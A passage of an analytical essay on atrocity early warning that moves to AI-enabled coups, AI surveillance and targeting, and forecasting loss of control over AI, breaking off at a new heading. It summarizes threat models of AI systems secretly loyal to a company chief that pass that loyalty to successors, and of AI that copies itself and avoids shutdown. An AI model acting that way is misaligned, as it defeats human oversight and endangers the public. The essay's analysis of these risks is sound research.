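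The Foreign Office had an atrocity prevention team, which Raymond and Ferguson both praised. Raymond said it had three to five people. Ferguson thought it was too junior to overrule the department's Sudan team, where she had seen persistent resistance to the idea of atrocity prevention. She gives this culture more weight than Raymond does, though she doesn't dispute the UAE's influence. In her experience, officials facing a crisis ask for more evidence and suffer no consequences for hesitating.

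Britain also had no protocol that required a decision once the evidence reached a certain point. The UN doesn't have one either. In early November 2025, its adviser on genocide prevention said that when his office sounds the alarm, "there has to be early action taken" (Global Issues, *Genocide prevention expert raises alarm over alleged Sudan atrocity crimes*, 2025). But no government has agreed in advance what that action would be or who would take it.

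Some of this has changed. ICAI found in its follow-up that Britain had launched a Coalition on Atrocity Prevention for Sudan and taken up more of the options from the 2024 paper. Human Rights Watch's *Investigating the Downfall of El Fasher, Sudan* (2026) noted that by February 2026 the danger had moved to the neighboring Kordofan region. When the MPs met in June, the RSF was threatening El Obeid, a city in Kordofan. A Foreign Office director said at the meeting that early reports had led to specific instructions to British embassies within days.

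### The rise and dismantling of the American system

The United States had done more than most governments to make specific officials responsible for preventing atrocities. In 2012, President Obama created an Atrocities Prevention Board of officials from across the government, which later became the Atrocity Early Warning Task Force. The Elie Wiesel Genocide and Atrocities Prevention Act of January 2019 made prevention official policy and required training for diplomats and reports to Congress. The Global Fragility Act authorized up to $200 million a year through fiscal year 2024 for a prevention and stabilization fund, and it lists the Early Warning Project's ranking as a possible guide for choosing priority countries.

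The ranking seems to have had limited influence on the choice of countries. In 2022 the Biden administration selected Haiti, Libya, Mozambique, Papua New Guinea and five countries in coastal West Africa, but not Myanmar or Sudan. The Act was meant to support ten-year partnerships, which are hard to form with a government that is killing its own citizens. The countries at greatest risk were therefore often the least suitable.

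The laws did not prevent the Trump administration from dismantling much of this system in 2025. The administration closed the US Agency for International Development, which had run many of the prevention programs. The State Department abolished its Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations, which had led its work on atrocity prevention and the Global Fragility Act. It also abolished its Office of Global Criminal Justice, which handled war crimes.

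American policy has since been mixed. In February 2026 the Treasury sanctioned three RSF commanders over El Fasher, after Britain and the European Union took similar steps, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Specter of Genocide Returns to Darfur*. But the United States has also sanctioned the International Criminal Court, and Smith said those sanctions effectively make it a crime to give the court evidence of atrocities.

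Raymond urged Britain to copy the American reforms, including a formal alert procedure, a legal duty on the secretary of state to decide whether atrocities are happening, and manuals for responding to them. These would have helped establish who was responsible for acting on warnings, but would not necessarily have saved El Fasher. In January 2025, while the American offices were still in place, the State Department formally determined that the RSF had committed genocide in Darfur. The United States had made the UAE a "major defense partner" only months earlier, and the siege continued after the determination.

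### Would better forecasts help?

Clionadh Raleigh rejects the assumption that governments would prevent more violence if forecasts were more accurate. She argues in Zapata and colleagues that everyone knows where today's conflicts are, and that this knowledge makes little difference to whether anyone responds. She adds that organizations in dangerous places use warnings to plan around violence, for instance to decide whether a road is safe or an office needs more guards, but rarely to stop it. She would therefore replace global forecasts with detailed local studies and a simple classification of places by how intense their violence is and how much it fluctuates.

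El Fasher supports her criticism but not her remedy. The Yale lab supplied the kind of local detail she recommends, including the position of vehicles at a minefield, and governments did little with that too. If governments fail to act because they lack the will or don't want to confront a valued ally, a local study faces the same obstacle as a global ranking.

De Franco's essay in the same collection doesn't address Raleigh directly, but it offers a partial reply. De Franco argues that people should judge a warning by its specific goal, which may be only to change what an official believes about how likely or important an atrocity is. By that standard, a warning can succeed even when prevention fails for other reasons. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it won't satisfy anyone who pays for early warning to save lives.

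A stronger reply is that forecasts matter most before a conflict becomes obvious. Raleigh's examples are wars already under way, when most of the easier options have gone. A forecast from 2019 or 2020 might have helped someone argue against withdrawing the peacekeepers from Darfur, though nobody can say whether that argument would have succeeded. Forecasts can help people who are willing to act choose better when and how to respond, and there seem to be enough of these people, at least in junior positions, for this to have some value.

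### How anyone could know that prevention worked

Macedonia is the usual example of success. In late 1992, during the war in Bosnia, President Kiro Gligorov asked the UN for troops, and the Security Council sent its first purely preventive force. About 1,000 soldiers, including several hundred Americans, patrolled the borders with Serbia and Albania. Macedonia stayed at peace until the mission ended in February 1999, when China vetoed an extension shortly after Macedonia had recognized Taiwan. Two years later, ethnic Albanian rebels began an insurgency.

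The sequence fits the claim that the soldiers kept the peace, but it also fits other explanations. Serbia was busy elsewhere and may never have meant to attack. The 1999 war in neighboring Kosovo sent hundreds of thousands of refugees into Macedonia and left weapons and experienced fighters nearby, so it could have caused the insurgency even if the UN had stayed. The mission's main purpose was to stop a war from spreading, so it may not have prevented a mass killing even if it worked.

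Peace alone is very weak evidence that a preventive mission works. Suppose a country has a 10% risk of mass killing, and an effective mission would cut this to 5%. The chance of no mass killing is 95% if the mission works and 90% if it does nothing. By Bayes' rule, peace multiplies the odds that the mission works by only 95/90, or about 1.06, so someone who started with even odds should end up 51% confident.

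Stronger evidence comes from cases in which violence had started and then stopped. After Kenya's disputed election in December 2007, more than 1,000 people died in two months of ethnic violence. Former UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan mediated a power-sharing agreement at the end of February 2008, and the killing subsided. The parties had been fighting over who would govern, and the agreement settled that question, so mediation could plausibly have stopped the violence. But the agreement came after the killing began, which makes it a success for crisis response more than for early warning. Kenya's next election, in 2013, was largely peaceful after years of preparation by Kenyan and foreign organizations. Leaders from the two communities that had fought hardest in 2008 were running on the same ticket, which also helped.

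The pause at El Fasher is unusually well documented, because the lab saw the vehicles stop and had a source who explained why. Another possible explanation is the loss of the RSF's commander in the area, which could have disrupted the attack. The Sudanese army announced that it had killed him the day after the Security Council voted. Documents or testimony from inside the RSF might show which explanation is right.

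Officials who succeed at prevention may never be able to prove it. Chapman told the MPs that she had raised the danger of a new war in northern Ethiopia with every Ethiopian minister she met. The war had looked imminent at the start of 2026 and less so by June, but she said she could never claim that it "has been prevented". A minister with a limited budget can expect little credit for spending it on prevention.

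### When governments do too much

Research on warnings concentrates on governments that did too little, partly because a massacre is easier to see than a wasted intervention. A government over-reacts if it acts on an imaginary or exaggerated threat, or if a much cheaper and safer response would have worked. In 2009 health authorities correctly predicted that swine flu would spread around the world but were slow to recognize how mild it was, and many countries paid for vaccine they didn't need.

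Libya may be an example involving atrocities. In March 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces were approaching the rebel city of Benghazi, and the Security Council authorized military action to protect civilians. NATO's air campaign helped the rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and years of civil conflict followed. The intervention may have prevented a genocide, but in 2016 the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that the British government had failed to see that the threat to civilians was overstated. Even if the threat was real, the campaign went well beyond defending Benghazi. Russia and China, which had abstained in the Security Council vote, cited Libya when they opposed action over Syria, so the intervention may have made later atrocities harder to stop.

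The same habits can produce both errors. Governments often overcorrect for their last failure. Deaths in Somalia made Washington too cautious about Rwanda, and guilt over Rwanda and Bosnia probably made Western leaders quicker to intervene in Libya. Officials also tend to accept evidence for a policy they already favor, whether that policy is to attack or to wait. More warnings could make things worse if governments receive more than they can assess and act on. Okorie points out that accounts relying only on potential victims may produce many false alarms, while those relying on potential perpetrators may miss real threats.

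The risk of over-reacting is a serious objection to sending troops on a weak warning. It is a much less serious objection to most of what people asked for over El Fasher, such as a public statement that genocidal killing was imminent, private pressure on the RSF's backer, or plans for people fleeing the city. If the warning had been wrong, the statement would have embarrassed Britain and the pressure might have annoyed an ally, but the plans would only have taken up some officials' time.

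## Forecasting AI-enabled political violence and mass surveillance

Political violence and mass surveillance happen in particular countries, so forecasters can start from existing country-level models. But those models were built on data from decades when rulers needed many people to kill or spy for the government, and AI could reduce that need.

### What the country model would notice

None of the roughly 30 inputs that the Early Warning Project lists for its 2025–26 model measures surveillance or technology. Some would change if a government used AI against its own people, because they measure the results of repression rather than the tools used. The following table covers the most relevant inputs, most of which come from V-Dem, a research project that asks country experts to rate political conditions. The coding details come from the Early Warning Project's 2022 data dictionary, except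 for censorship, which is not in that version.

| Input | What it records | Response to AI-enabled repression |
|---|---|---|
| Government censorship | Experts' ratings of censorship | Should register automated censorship that experts can detect |
| Freedom of discussion | Whether people can discuss politics openly at home and in public | Should register surveillance that frightens people into silence |
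| Inequality in civil liberties by social group | Whether some groups have far fewer liberties than everyone else | Should register surveillance of a minority but not of the whole population |
| Civil society repression | Only violent efforts to wipe out independent organizations | Would miss surveillance that stops organizations from forming |
| Political killing | Only systematic killing that top leaders typically approve | Would register nothing until the killing was under way |
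| Coup attempts | Any attempt in the current year or the four before it | Would miss a sitting leader who seizes more power |

The civil society input has an especially high threshold for repression. Its examples are Stalinist Russia, Nazi Germany and Maoist China, so a government that used AI to identify organizers early and quietly threaten them would get the same score as a country where people can organize freely.

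The coup data come from the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who count open, illegal attempts by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the sitting leader. They would not count a president's use of AI to cancel elections, because the sitting leader would stay in office. They might not count an attempt to seize power by the head of an AI company either, because that person is not a state insider.

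Other inputs, such as infant mortality and past mass killings, lower the model's risk estimates for rich, stable countries. None of the top 30 countries on the 2025–26 list is a rich democracy. That is sensible for forecasting the kinds of mass killing that have happened before, but the United States leads in AI, so it is one of the places where a new kind of seizure of power might be attempted first.

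Forecasters could add digital inputs, as the Kofi Annan Foundation's *Electoral Vulnerability Index 2025-2026* does for election violence. It includes one list of the 15 countries most at risk and a second that takes account of social media and digital tools, so readers can see where technology might push an election into violence. Doing the same for mass killing would be harder, because onsets are so rare that the technology would change several times before enough cases had occurred to show whether the new inputs helped.

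### Coups with fewer conspirators

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the most detailed case that AI could break the old patterns. It starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to obey orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running, which gives all of these people some power to refuse. Established democracies rarely have coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. If AI systems replaced enough soldiers, officials and workers, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

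An invented example shows how much the number of people matters. Suppose each person in a plot has a 95% chance of going along with it and keeping quiet, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses or talks is 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰) if the plot needs 100 people, 36% if it needs 20, and 77% if it needs five.

Real conspirators watch one another, so their decisions depend on each other. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) treats a coup as a coordination problem, in which officers, citizens and politicians must act without being sure what the others will do. An officer who expects the plot to fail has a good reason to stay out of it, and staying out makes failure more likely. A force of machines that all obeyed one person would not have this coordination problem.

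Forethought identifies three dangers. AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader, for instance because a head of state insists that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. They might be secretly loyal to someone, such as the chief executive of the company that built them, and pass that loyalty on to later systems they help design. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. Coup plotters would not need to control the whole army, because in past coups a few battalions have been enough when they could keep other units from intervening.

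These dangers would cause a coup forecast to overestimate some risks and underestimate others. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* describes a model, tested on 150 countries between 1980 and 2024, whose warning signs include a government's shrinking ability to pay its soldiers and satisfy its elites. A government that replaced its soldiers with robots, which don't need wages, might face less risk of mutiny than the model estimated. At the same time, the risk that its leader would seize absolute power might rise without affecting any of the model's inputs.

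A leader who planned a massacre with a few aides and a fleet of drones would also have fewer participants who could warn the outside world. The UN learned of the Rwandan militia's preparations from a militia trainer, and the researchers watching El Fasher relied partly on a confidential source. Outsiders might still notice the drone purchases, but buying weapons is a much more ambiguous sign than an order to register victims.

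All this depends on AI that can replace soldiers and officials, and Forethought said in April 2025 that the necessary abilities were far beyond those of existing systems. AI's hacking ability has improved quickly since then. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, so that they could secure their software. *The coup that arrived early* argues that this already fits Forethought's description of exclusive access, however good the intentions. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* raises almost the opposite concern, that similar skills will spread and let ever smaller groups disrupt important digital infrastructure at a critical moment.

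The case for exclusive access is weaker than it looked in April, because Anthropic publicly released a model of the same class in June, though with safeguards that limit its use for hacking. The second argument shows at most that small groups could cause more disruption, and disrupting a country's computer systems is much easier than taking over its government and staying in power.

The most important objection is that AI can show a ruler who the opponents are, but people still have to arrest them, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. The political scientist Jie (Jason) Lian called this authoritarian AI's "last-mile problem" in the Journal of Democracy in October 2026. His objection describes current governments well, but it doesn't refute Forethought, whose scenario begins when machines can make the arrests too. The disagreement is therefore mostly about when, or whether, robots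 will be able to replace police and soldiers. Forecasters should watch for that replacement more closely than for improvements in surveillance.

Warning about coups could also backfire. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post summarizing the Forethought report, suggested that leaders who believed the warning might install allies in AI companies so that any coup would at least favor their side. Another replied that only one small group can win such a contest, so leaders would do better to join forces against all coups. The first commenter pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had both propped up dictators of very doubtful loyalty. Atrocity forecasters seldom have to worry about this, because an official who reads a report on a country such as Chad usually can't use it to seize power there.

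### Facebook and the Rohingya

Algorithms have already played a part in mass violence. The best-known example is Myanmar, where army officers and Buddhist nationalists used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya before and during the killings of 2017. A recommendation algorithm far simpler than today's AI chose which posts people saw in their news feeds.

Many people in Myanmar used the internet mainly through Facebook. In 2018 The New York Times reported that hundreds of military personnel had secretly run pages about pop stars and other popular subjects, then used them to spread false stories and inflammatory posts. The UN's fact-finding mission called Facebook's response slow and ineffective. Reuters found that in early 2015 the company had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts. A consultancy that Facebook hired concluded that the company had not done enough to stop people from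 using the platform to incite violence, and Facebook agreed.

Facebook had also received warnings. David Madden, a technology entrepreneur in Myanmar, told Reuters that he had visited the company's headquarters in May 2015 and compared Facebook's possible role to that of radio in the Rwandan genocide. The army's main attack came two years later, and Facebook removed the army chief's account a year after that, in August 2018.

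It is much less clear how many deaths Facebook caused. Amnesty International argued in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that the company's algorithms promoted anti-Rohingya posts because such posts kept people on the site. The UN mission was more cautious and called for an independent study of how far posts had led to violence. The army had driven out large numbers of Rohingya in 1978 and the early 1990s, before Facebook existed, and soldiers who burned villages in 2017 were acting under orders.

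*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott 2014) compared Rwandan villages that could receive a radio station broadcasting hatred of Tutsis with villages where hills blocked the signal, and attributed about 10% of participation in the genocide to the broadcasts. Nobody has a comparable estimate for Myanmar, where Facebook's effect may have been similar. If it was, Facebook contributed to many deaths, but a forecaster who ignored it would still have been right to rank Myanmar first.

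### Choosing targets with AI

Israel's military has used AI to help decide whom and what to bomb in Gaza. It said in November 2023 that a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", helped it produce targets quickly. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a second system, Lavender, which rated how likely individual Palestinians were to be militants.

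According to these officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. A sample check had found it wrong about 10% of the time. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male. In the first weeks, commanders allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each low-ranking militant. The military disputes this account. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, denies using AI to identify militants and says analysts examine each target independently.

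If the officers are right, about 3,700 of the people marked were not militants by the military's own standard. At 20 seconds each, one person could have reviewed the whole list in 206 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work. This is an example of AI reducing the number of people needed for large-scale violence. However, people decided how many civilian deaths were acceptable and how much checking to do. The same commanders could have bombed as heavily without AI, though probably not with individual names attached to so many strikes.

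It also shows why requiring human approval may achieve little. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) describes Anthropic's proposal to keep a person in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike. That person could remain in the chain while spending only 20 seconds on each decision.

There is less evidence of weapons choosing their own targets. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had attacked retreating fighters the year before with armed drones, including a Turkish model that could strike without contact with an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had operated autonomously in that attack or had killed anyone, although many news reports described the attack as the first killing by an autonomous weapon.

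The Early Warning Project's record leaves out most killing across borders. It will therefore omit much AI-assisted bombing, because armies tend to use their most advanced weapons against foreign enemies.

### Why older causes may still matter more

Iran provides some evidence that AI has changed less than these examples suggest. After the 2022 protests, the government installed AI-driven cameras to identify women who broke its dress code. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that many women kept defying the code, and that the cameras did not stop millions from joining protests across all 31 provinces in January 2026. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

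Even a tenth of that toll would pass the Early Warning Project's threshold for a mass killing, if most of the dead were civilians the government had targeted as opponents. The project had ranked Iran 15th weeks earlier, using a model with no data on the cameras. If the project records the onset of a mass killing in Iran in 2026, that ranking will count as a successful warning.

*AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) questions the common assumption that AI helps autocracies more than democracies. In *Will AI create permanent dictatorships*, a discussion led by the political scientist Rory Truex, Molly Roberts compares AI with social media, which many people expected to spread democracy. Protesters used social media to organize and governments used it to repress them, and the result depended on who used it better.

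This is a good reason to keep the existing country models, but not to rely on them alone. Rwanda's killers needed little more than machetes, so mass killing will remain possible without AI. The worry is that AI could make it possible for rulers who previously couldn't find enough people willing to kill, and most records of past atrocities don't cover rulers who gave up for that reason.

### Surveillance has no clear beginning

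A mass killing has an onset, even if coders disagree about the year, but mass surveillance usually builds up through many small purchases and legal changes. For example, a city installs cameras, the police add facial recognition, another agency connects the footage to phone records, and a new law removes the need for a warrant. Any of these steps might make the system capable of suppressing opposition, and nobody may notice when that happens.

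A yearly list of countries at risk of new episodes therefore fits surveillance poorly. An alternative is to forecast a political change that surveillance might help bring about. V-Dem uses three machine-learning methods and more than 400 variables to estimate the chance that a country will move substantially toward autocracy within two years. The base rate for such moves is about 4% over two years, so if the forecasts had 80% sensitivity and specificity, about 14% of warnings would be correct. That is better than for mass killing, but there would still be six false alarms for every correct warning.

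V-Dem counts a move toward autocracy when a country drops to a lower category on a scale of regimes. China was already in the lowest category before it built its surveillance system in Xinjiang, so V-Dem could not have counted a further drop. A national score also captures little of what happens in one region or to one minority. Forecasting the severity of surveillance year by year, as Hegre recommends for deaths in conflict, would avoid both problems if someone could measure it.

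Existing indices measure parts of it:

- Steven Feldstein's AI Global Surveillance Index found in 2019 that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance. It records which technologies a country has and where they came from, not whether the government abuses them, so many democracies are on it.
- Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net* rates internet freedom each year, including surveillance and censorship.
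- V-Dem's partner, the Digital Society Project, asks experts how thoroughly governments monitor social media and how often they shut down the internet.

*AI-amplified democratic backsliding* proposes a new country index of AI's effects on democracy, on the grounds that most evaluations of AI risk cover companies and their models rather than countries. The index would be designed largely to raise awareness. To be useful for forecasting, an index would need several years of comparable scores from before the harm occurred.

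*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) looks for authoritarian practices in any country, instead of first dividing countries into democracies and autocracies. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers detail how AI systems can enable authoritarianism* summarizes the paper's argument that AI can extend the reach of such practices, lower their cost and make it harder to hold anyone responsible. This approach suits surveillance better than ranking regimes does, because a police force in a democracy may buy the same system as one in a dictatorship.

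### What was visible in Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in northwestern China, is home to about 12 million Uyghurs, most of whom are Muslim. In the spring of 2017 the authorities began detaining them and other Muslim minorities in camps, a million or more people by later estimates. The following table lists signs that outsiders could see at the time.

| Date | Sign | Public source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Beijing launches a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism in the region | Chinese state media |
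| August 2016 | Chen Quanguo, who had built a dense network of police stations in Tibet, becomes Xinjiang's party secretary | Chinese state media |
| November 2016 | Police are recalling residents' passports | Human Rights Watch |
| March 2017 | Job advertisements show a steep rise in police recruitment | Adrian Zenz and James Leibold |
| September 2017 | Thousands of people have been held in "political education" centers since April | Human Rights Watch |
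| February 2018 | Police are using a data system that flags people for investigation | Human Rights Watch |

Some outsiders therefore noticed several months ahead that a severe crackdown was coming: human rights researchers, scholars reading job advertisements, and reporters such as those at Radio Free Asia's Uyghur service. But none of the signs before April 2017 revealed that the authorities were about to build camps for a large share of the population.

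The Early Warning Project's model forecasts mass killing, and the camps in Xinjiang did not meet its definition because nobody has documented enough deliberate killings there. China ranked 27th in 2025–26, high enough to be on the list, but the ranking provides no information about Xinjiang. A researcher could defensibly date the start of mass surveillance there to 2009, when the authorities expanded policing after deadly riots, or to 2014, 2016 or 2017. A forecast issued in 2015 might be early, late or correct, depending on the date chosen.

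The police recruitment in Xinjiang was one of the clearest signs, and it happened because surveillance still needed so many people. Zenz and Leibold counted about 90,000 advertised security jobs in the year after Chen Quanguo arrived. Officers had to staff checkpoints, visit homes and type what they found into the system. If AI could do most of this work, a government could build a similar system with far fewer job advertisements for scholars to find. Researchers would have to rely more on purchases of cameras, software and computing power, which are harder to interpret because governments also buy these for ordinary purposes.

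### Whether AI surveillance works

The best evidence that AI surveillance reduces protest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a study of Chinese government contracts for facial recognition. Local governments bought more of it after unrest in their area. To test whether it reduced later unrest, the economists used the weather, which affects whether people protest but not what the police have already bought. Weather that usually brought people onto the streets led to less unrest in places that had bought more facial recognition than in places that had bought less.

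The unrest data came from news reports. If surveillance also discourages people from talking to journalists, some of the decline may be in reporting rather than in protest. The study also can't show whether people became less angry or only more afraid.

Digital surveillance may make repression more precise rather than less common. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they adopted it. Arrests of political activists and spending on public security rose, while spending on public services fell. Xu argues that a government that can identify its most determined opponents has less need to keep everyone else content.

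Other researchers stress the limits of AI-enabled repression. *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes a study of Chinese censorship that describes a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". Frightened people hide their opinions, so the data used to train the AI contain less information about what they think. In the study, censorship systems were less accurate where there had already been more repression, and their accuracy fell most during crises, when people revealed their real views and the government most needed to identify dissent.

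Anastasopoulos and Lian also raise the base-rate problem, which affects atrocity forecasting too. Suppose a system with 99% sensitivity and specificity scans a population in which one person in 10,000 is a real threat to the government. By the earlier precision formula, only about 1% of the people it flags will be threats. The government can ignore most of the alerts, which wastes its investment, or act on them and anger many loyal people. Anastasopoulos and Lian think better AI can't remove this dilemma, partly because people keep changing their behavior to avoid detection.

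China's pandemic health codes are their main example. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red code that determined where they could go. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned codes red to stop bank customers from traveling to a protest about their frozen savings. Public anger at the controls contributed to nationwide demonstrations that November, and the government dropped most of its restrictions within weeks.

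The dilemma is probably much weaker when the targets are a small minority, as in Xinjiang. In one week of June 2017, the data system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to Chinese police documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. The police sent 15,683 of them (64%) to camps and placed 706 (3%) in criminal detention. A system that flagged so many people was probably wrong about most of them, but Uyghurs make up less than 1% of China's population and had no way to punish the government for its mistakes. False alarms restrain a government only if it fears the people it wrongly accuses, and the victims of atrocities are usually minorities. Forecasters should therefore not be much reassured by the argument that AI surveillance is inaccurate.

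Anastasopoulos and Lian acknowledge that AI is also better at finding people the government already suspects than at discovering unknown opponents. Someone planning an atrocity against an ethnic or religious group may only need to find people who are already known, because a list of the group's members already exists.

### Recent disputes in democracies

In August 2025, The Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated, found evidence that supported parts of the report, and cut off some of the unit's services in September, saying its terms did not allow mass surveillance of civilians. Journalists discovered the problem before Microsoft did, although the company had been selling services to the unit for years.

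The largest American dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which kept it out of military contracts. In August a federal judge in California found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one (Federal Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The majority accepted the government's concern that an AI model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation.

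The dispute shows that a restriction on mass surveillance can be expensive for the company that imposes it. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Forethought recommends that AI companies add rules to their government contracts against helping with coups, but other companies may now be less willing to try. The dispute does not show that the Pentagon was planning mass surveillance, since a government can object to a restriction without intending to do what the restriction forbids.

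Disputes like these help forecasters by making information public. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on records that The Intercept obtained by suing. In China, a company that refused such a request probably couldn't say so. This biases the evidence, because the countries with the most public controversy over AI surveillance may be those where courts and journalists still restrain it.

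### When surveillance hides the evidence

Atrocity warnings depend on people who are willing to report what they see, and surveillance can silence them. Xinjiang's data system flagged foreign contacts and the use of some foreign messaging apps as suspicious. Many Uyghurs deleted the contact details of relatives abroad from their phones. Police detained family members of Radio Free Asia's reporters, and officials followed visiting foreign journalists. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes censorship that covers public and private life and now relies on powerful AI.

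Better surveillance also worsens the country models' existing weakness in closed countries. V-Dem's experts can rate only what they learn about, so a dangerous country might seem stable. Missing news can be a sign of danger, but governments cut communications for many reasons. Iran shut down most internet access during the January 2026 protests, which is one reason estimates of the death toll vary so much.

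Shutdowns and surveillance may also accompany different kinds of violence. In *Repression Technology* (2020), Anita Gohdes studied records of killings by the Syrian government. The killings were more often targeted at individuals where internet access was good and more often indiscriminate where it was poor. A government that wants to find its opponents has a reason to leave the network on, so a working internet connection does not mean that people are safe.

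Investigators have found some ways around the silence. In 2020, BuzzFeed News reporters noticed that the Chinese mapping service Baidu showed blank squares over certain places in Xinjiang. They checked those places on other satellite images and found more than 260 large compounds that appeared to be camps or prisons. The discovery came three years after the mass detentions began, too late to serve as an early warning.

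Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that several harms from AI, including surveillance, disinformation and concentrated power, could make each other worse. Xinjiang gives some idea of how they might interact. A government that can silence witnesses can more easily spread a false account of what it is doing, which helps it avoid pressure to stop. Bales presents such a catastrophe as plausible rather than inevitable. Forecasting surveillance and violence separately would miss that surveillance can make violence easier to commit and harder to see.

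### Using AI to watch for atrocities

AI can also help the people who issue warnings. In the collection by Zapata and colleagues, Quscondy Abdulshafi argues that human analysts can no longer keep up with the relevant material on social media. Abdulshafi proposes that the Holocaust Museum's genocide prevention center work with a company such as Facebook, which has the data and the technology but lacks expertise in atrocities. They would start with a few urgent countries chosen by the Early Warning Project.

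Privacy rules might stop the company from sharing data, and it might not want to reveal how its algorithms spread posts. The Museum might hesitate to work with a company that had drawn so much criticism. Software is also poor at interpreting local dialects and coded insults, which are often what analysts most need to understand. Current language models handle far more languages than the tools available when Abdulshafi was writing in 2022, but it still takes people with local knowledge to tell whether a phrase is a joke or a threat in a particular town.

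AI monitors have the same false alarm problem as the secret police. If software scans a million posts a day and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, analysts will receive about 10,000 false alerts daily. AI is therefore more promising for sorting and translating evidence about a country analysts already consider dangerous than for searching the whole world.

Warnings to civilians avoid part of this problem because they concern a specific, imminent event. During Syria's civil war, the company Hala Systems combined reports from plane spotters with data from acoustic sensors and used software to predict where aircraft would strike. It then sent alerts to phones and sirens, typically a few minutes before a strike. The company estimated that the alerts reduced casualties by a fifth or more in heavily bombed areas. That figure is hard to check, but people can take shelter with little effort and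 without waiting for a foreign government to act.

The data that help protect people can also endanger them. Yale's researchers used phone locations to trace a militia's links to Abu Dhabi, but a militia could use similar data to find families hiding from it. An organization that collects reports from threatened villages is also building a list of witnesses that attackers could use. It can reduce the danger by storing less information and deleting it sooner, but it will then have less evidence to convince skeptical officials.

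## Forecasting loss of control over AI

Atrocity forecasters can build and test models because they have past cases, many countries to compare and conditions that mostly change slowly. People forecasting loss of control over AI have none of these. AI systems have already done things their developers did not want, but none has resisted correction on a catastrophic scale, so there are no past cases of catastrophic loss of control to learn from.

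A forecaster of global catastrophe also has only one world to observe, which gives one observation a year. Fifty years without a catastrophe would give 50 observations with the same outcome. The Early Warning Project, by contrast, can check its forecast against 168 countries each year, about two of which have a new mass killing. Treating each leading AI company as a separate case wouldn't help much, because the companies use similar methods and a catastrophe that began at one of them could affect everyone.

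AI systems also change much faster than countries do. In March 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the risk from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) dealt mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and one other model. A statistical model fitted to the behavior of one generation of AI could be out of date before anyone has tested it.

That leaves two kinds of evidence: the judgment of people who have studied the question or who forecast other questions well, and precursors, which are smaller events that may show a catastrophe has become more likely.

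### The 2022 tournament

The largest attempt to collect such judgments is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then worked in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organizers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy, because they wanted to see whether the two groups would come to agree.

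The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The following table shows the median estimates. The first two rows come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the others from the tournament's full report. In the AI rows, the experts are AI specialists.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
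| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |

The AI questions are the closest thing to a large set of forecasts of loss of control. But they count deaths, so they leave out a loss of control that kills few people, and they may include deaths from deliberate misuse.

Months of argument did little to bring the groups' views closer. The institute then ran a smaller project in which people who were very worried about AI and skeptics looked for questions that would settle their disagreement. The two sides were about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The most useful question they found was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about one point of the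 gap.

The two groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects in that time, such as a major fall in population or extinction, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would arrive.

### How the forecasters have scored since

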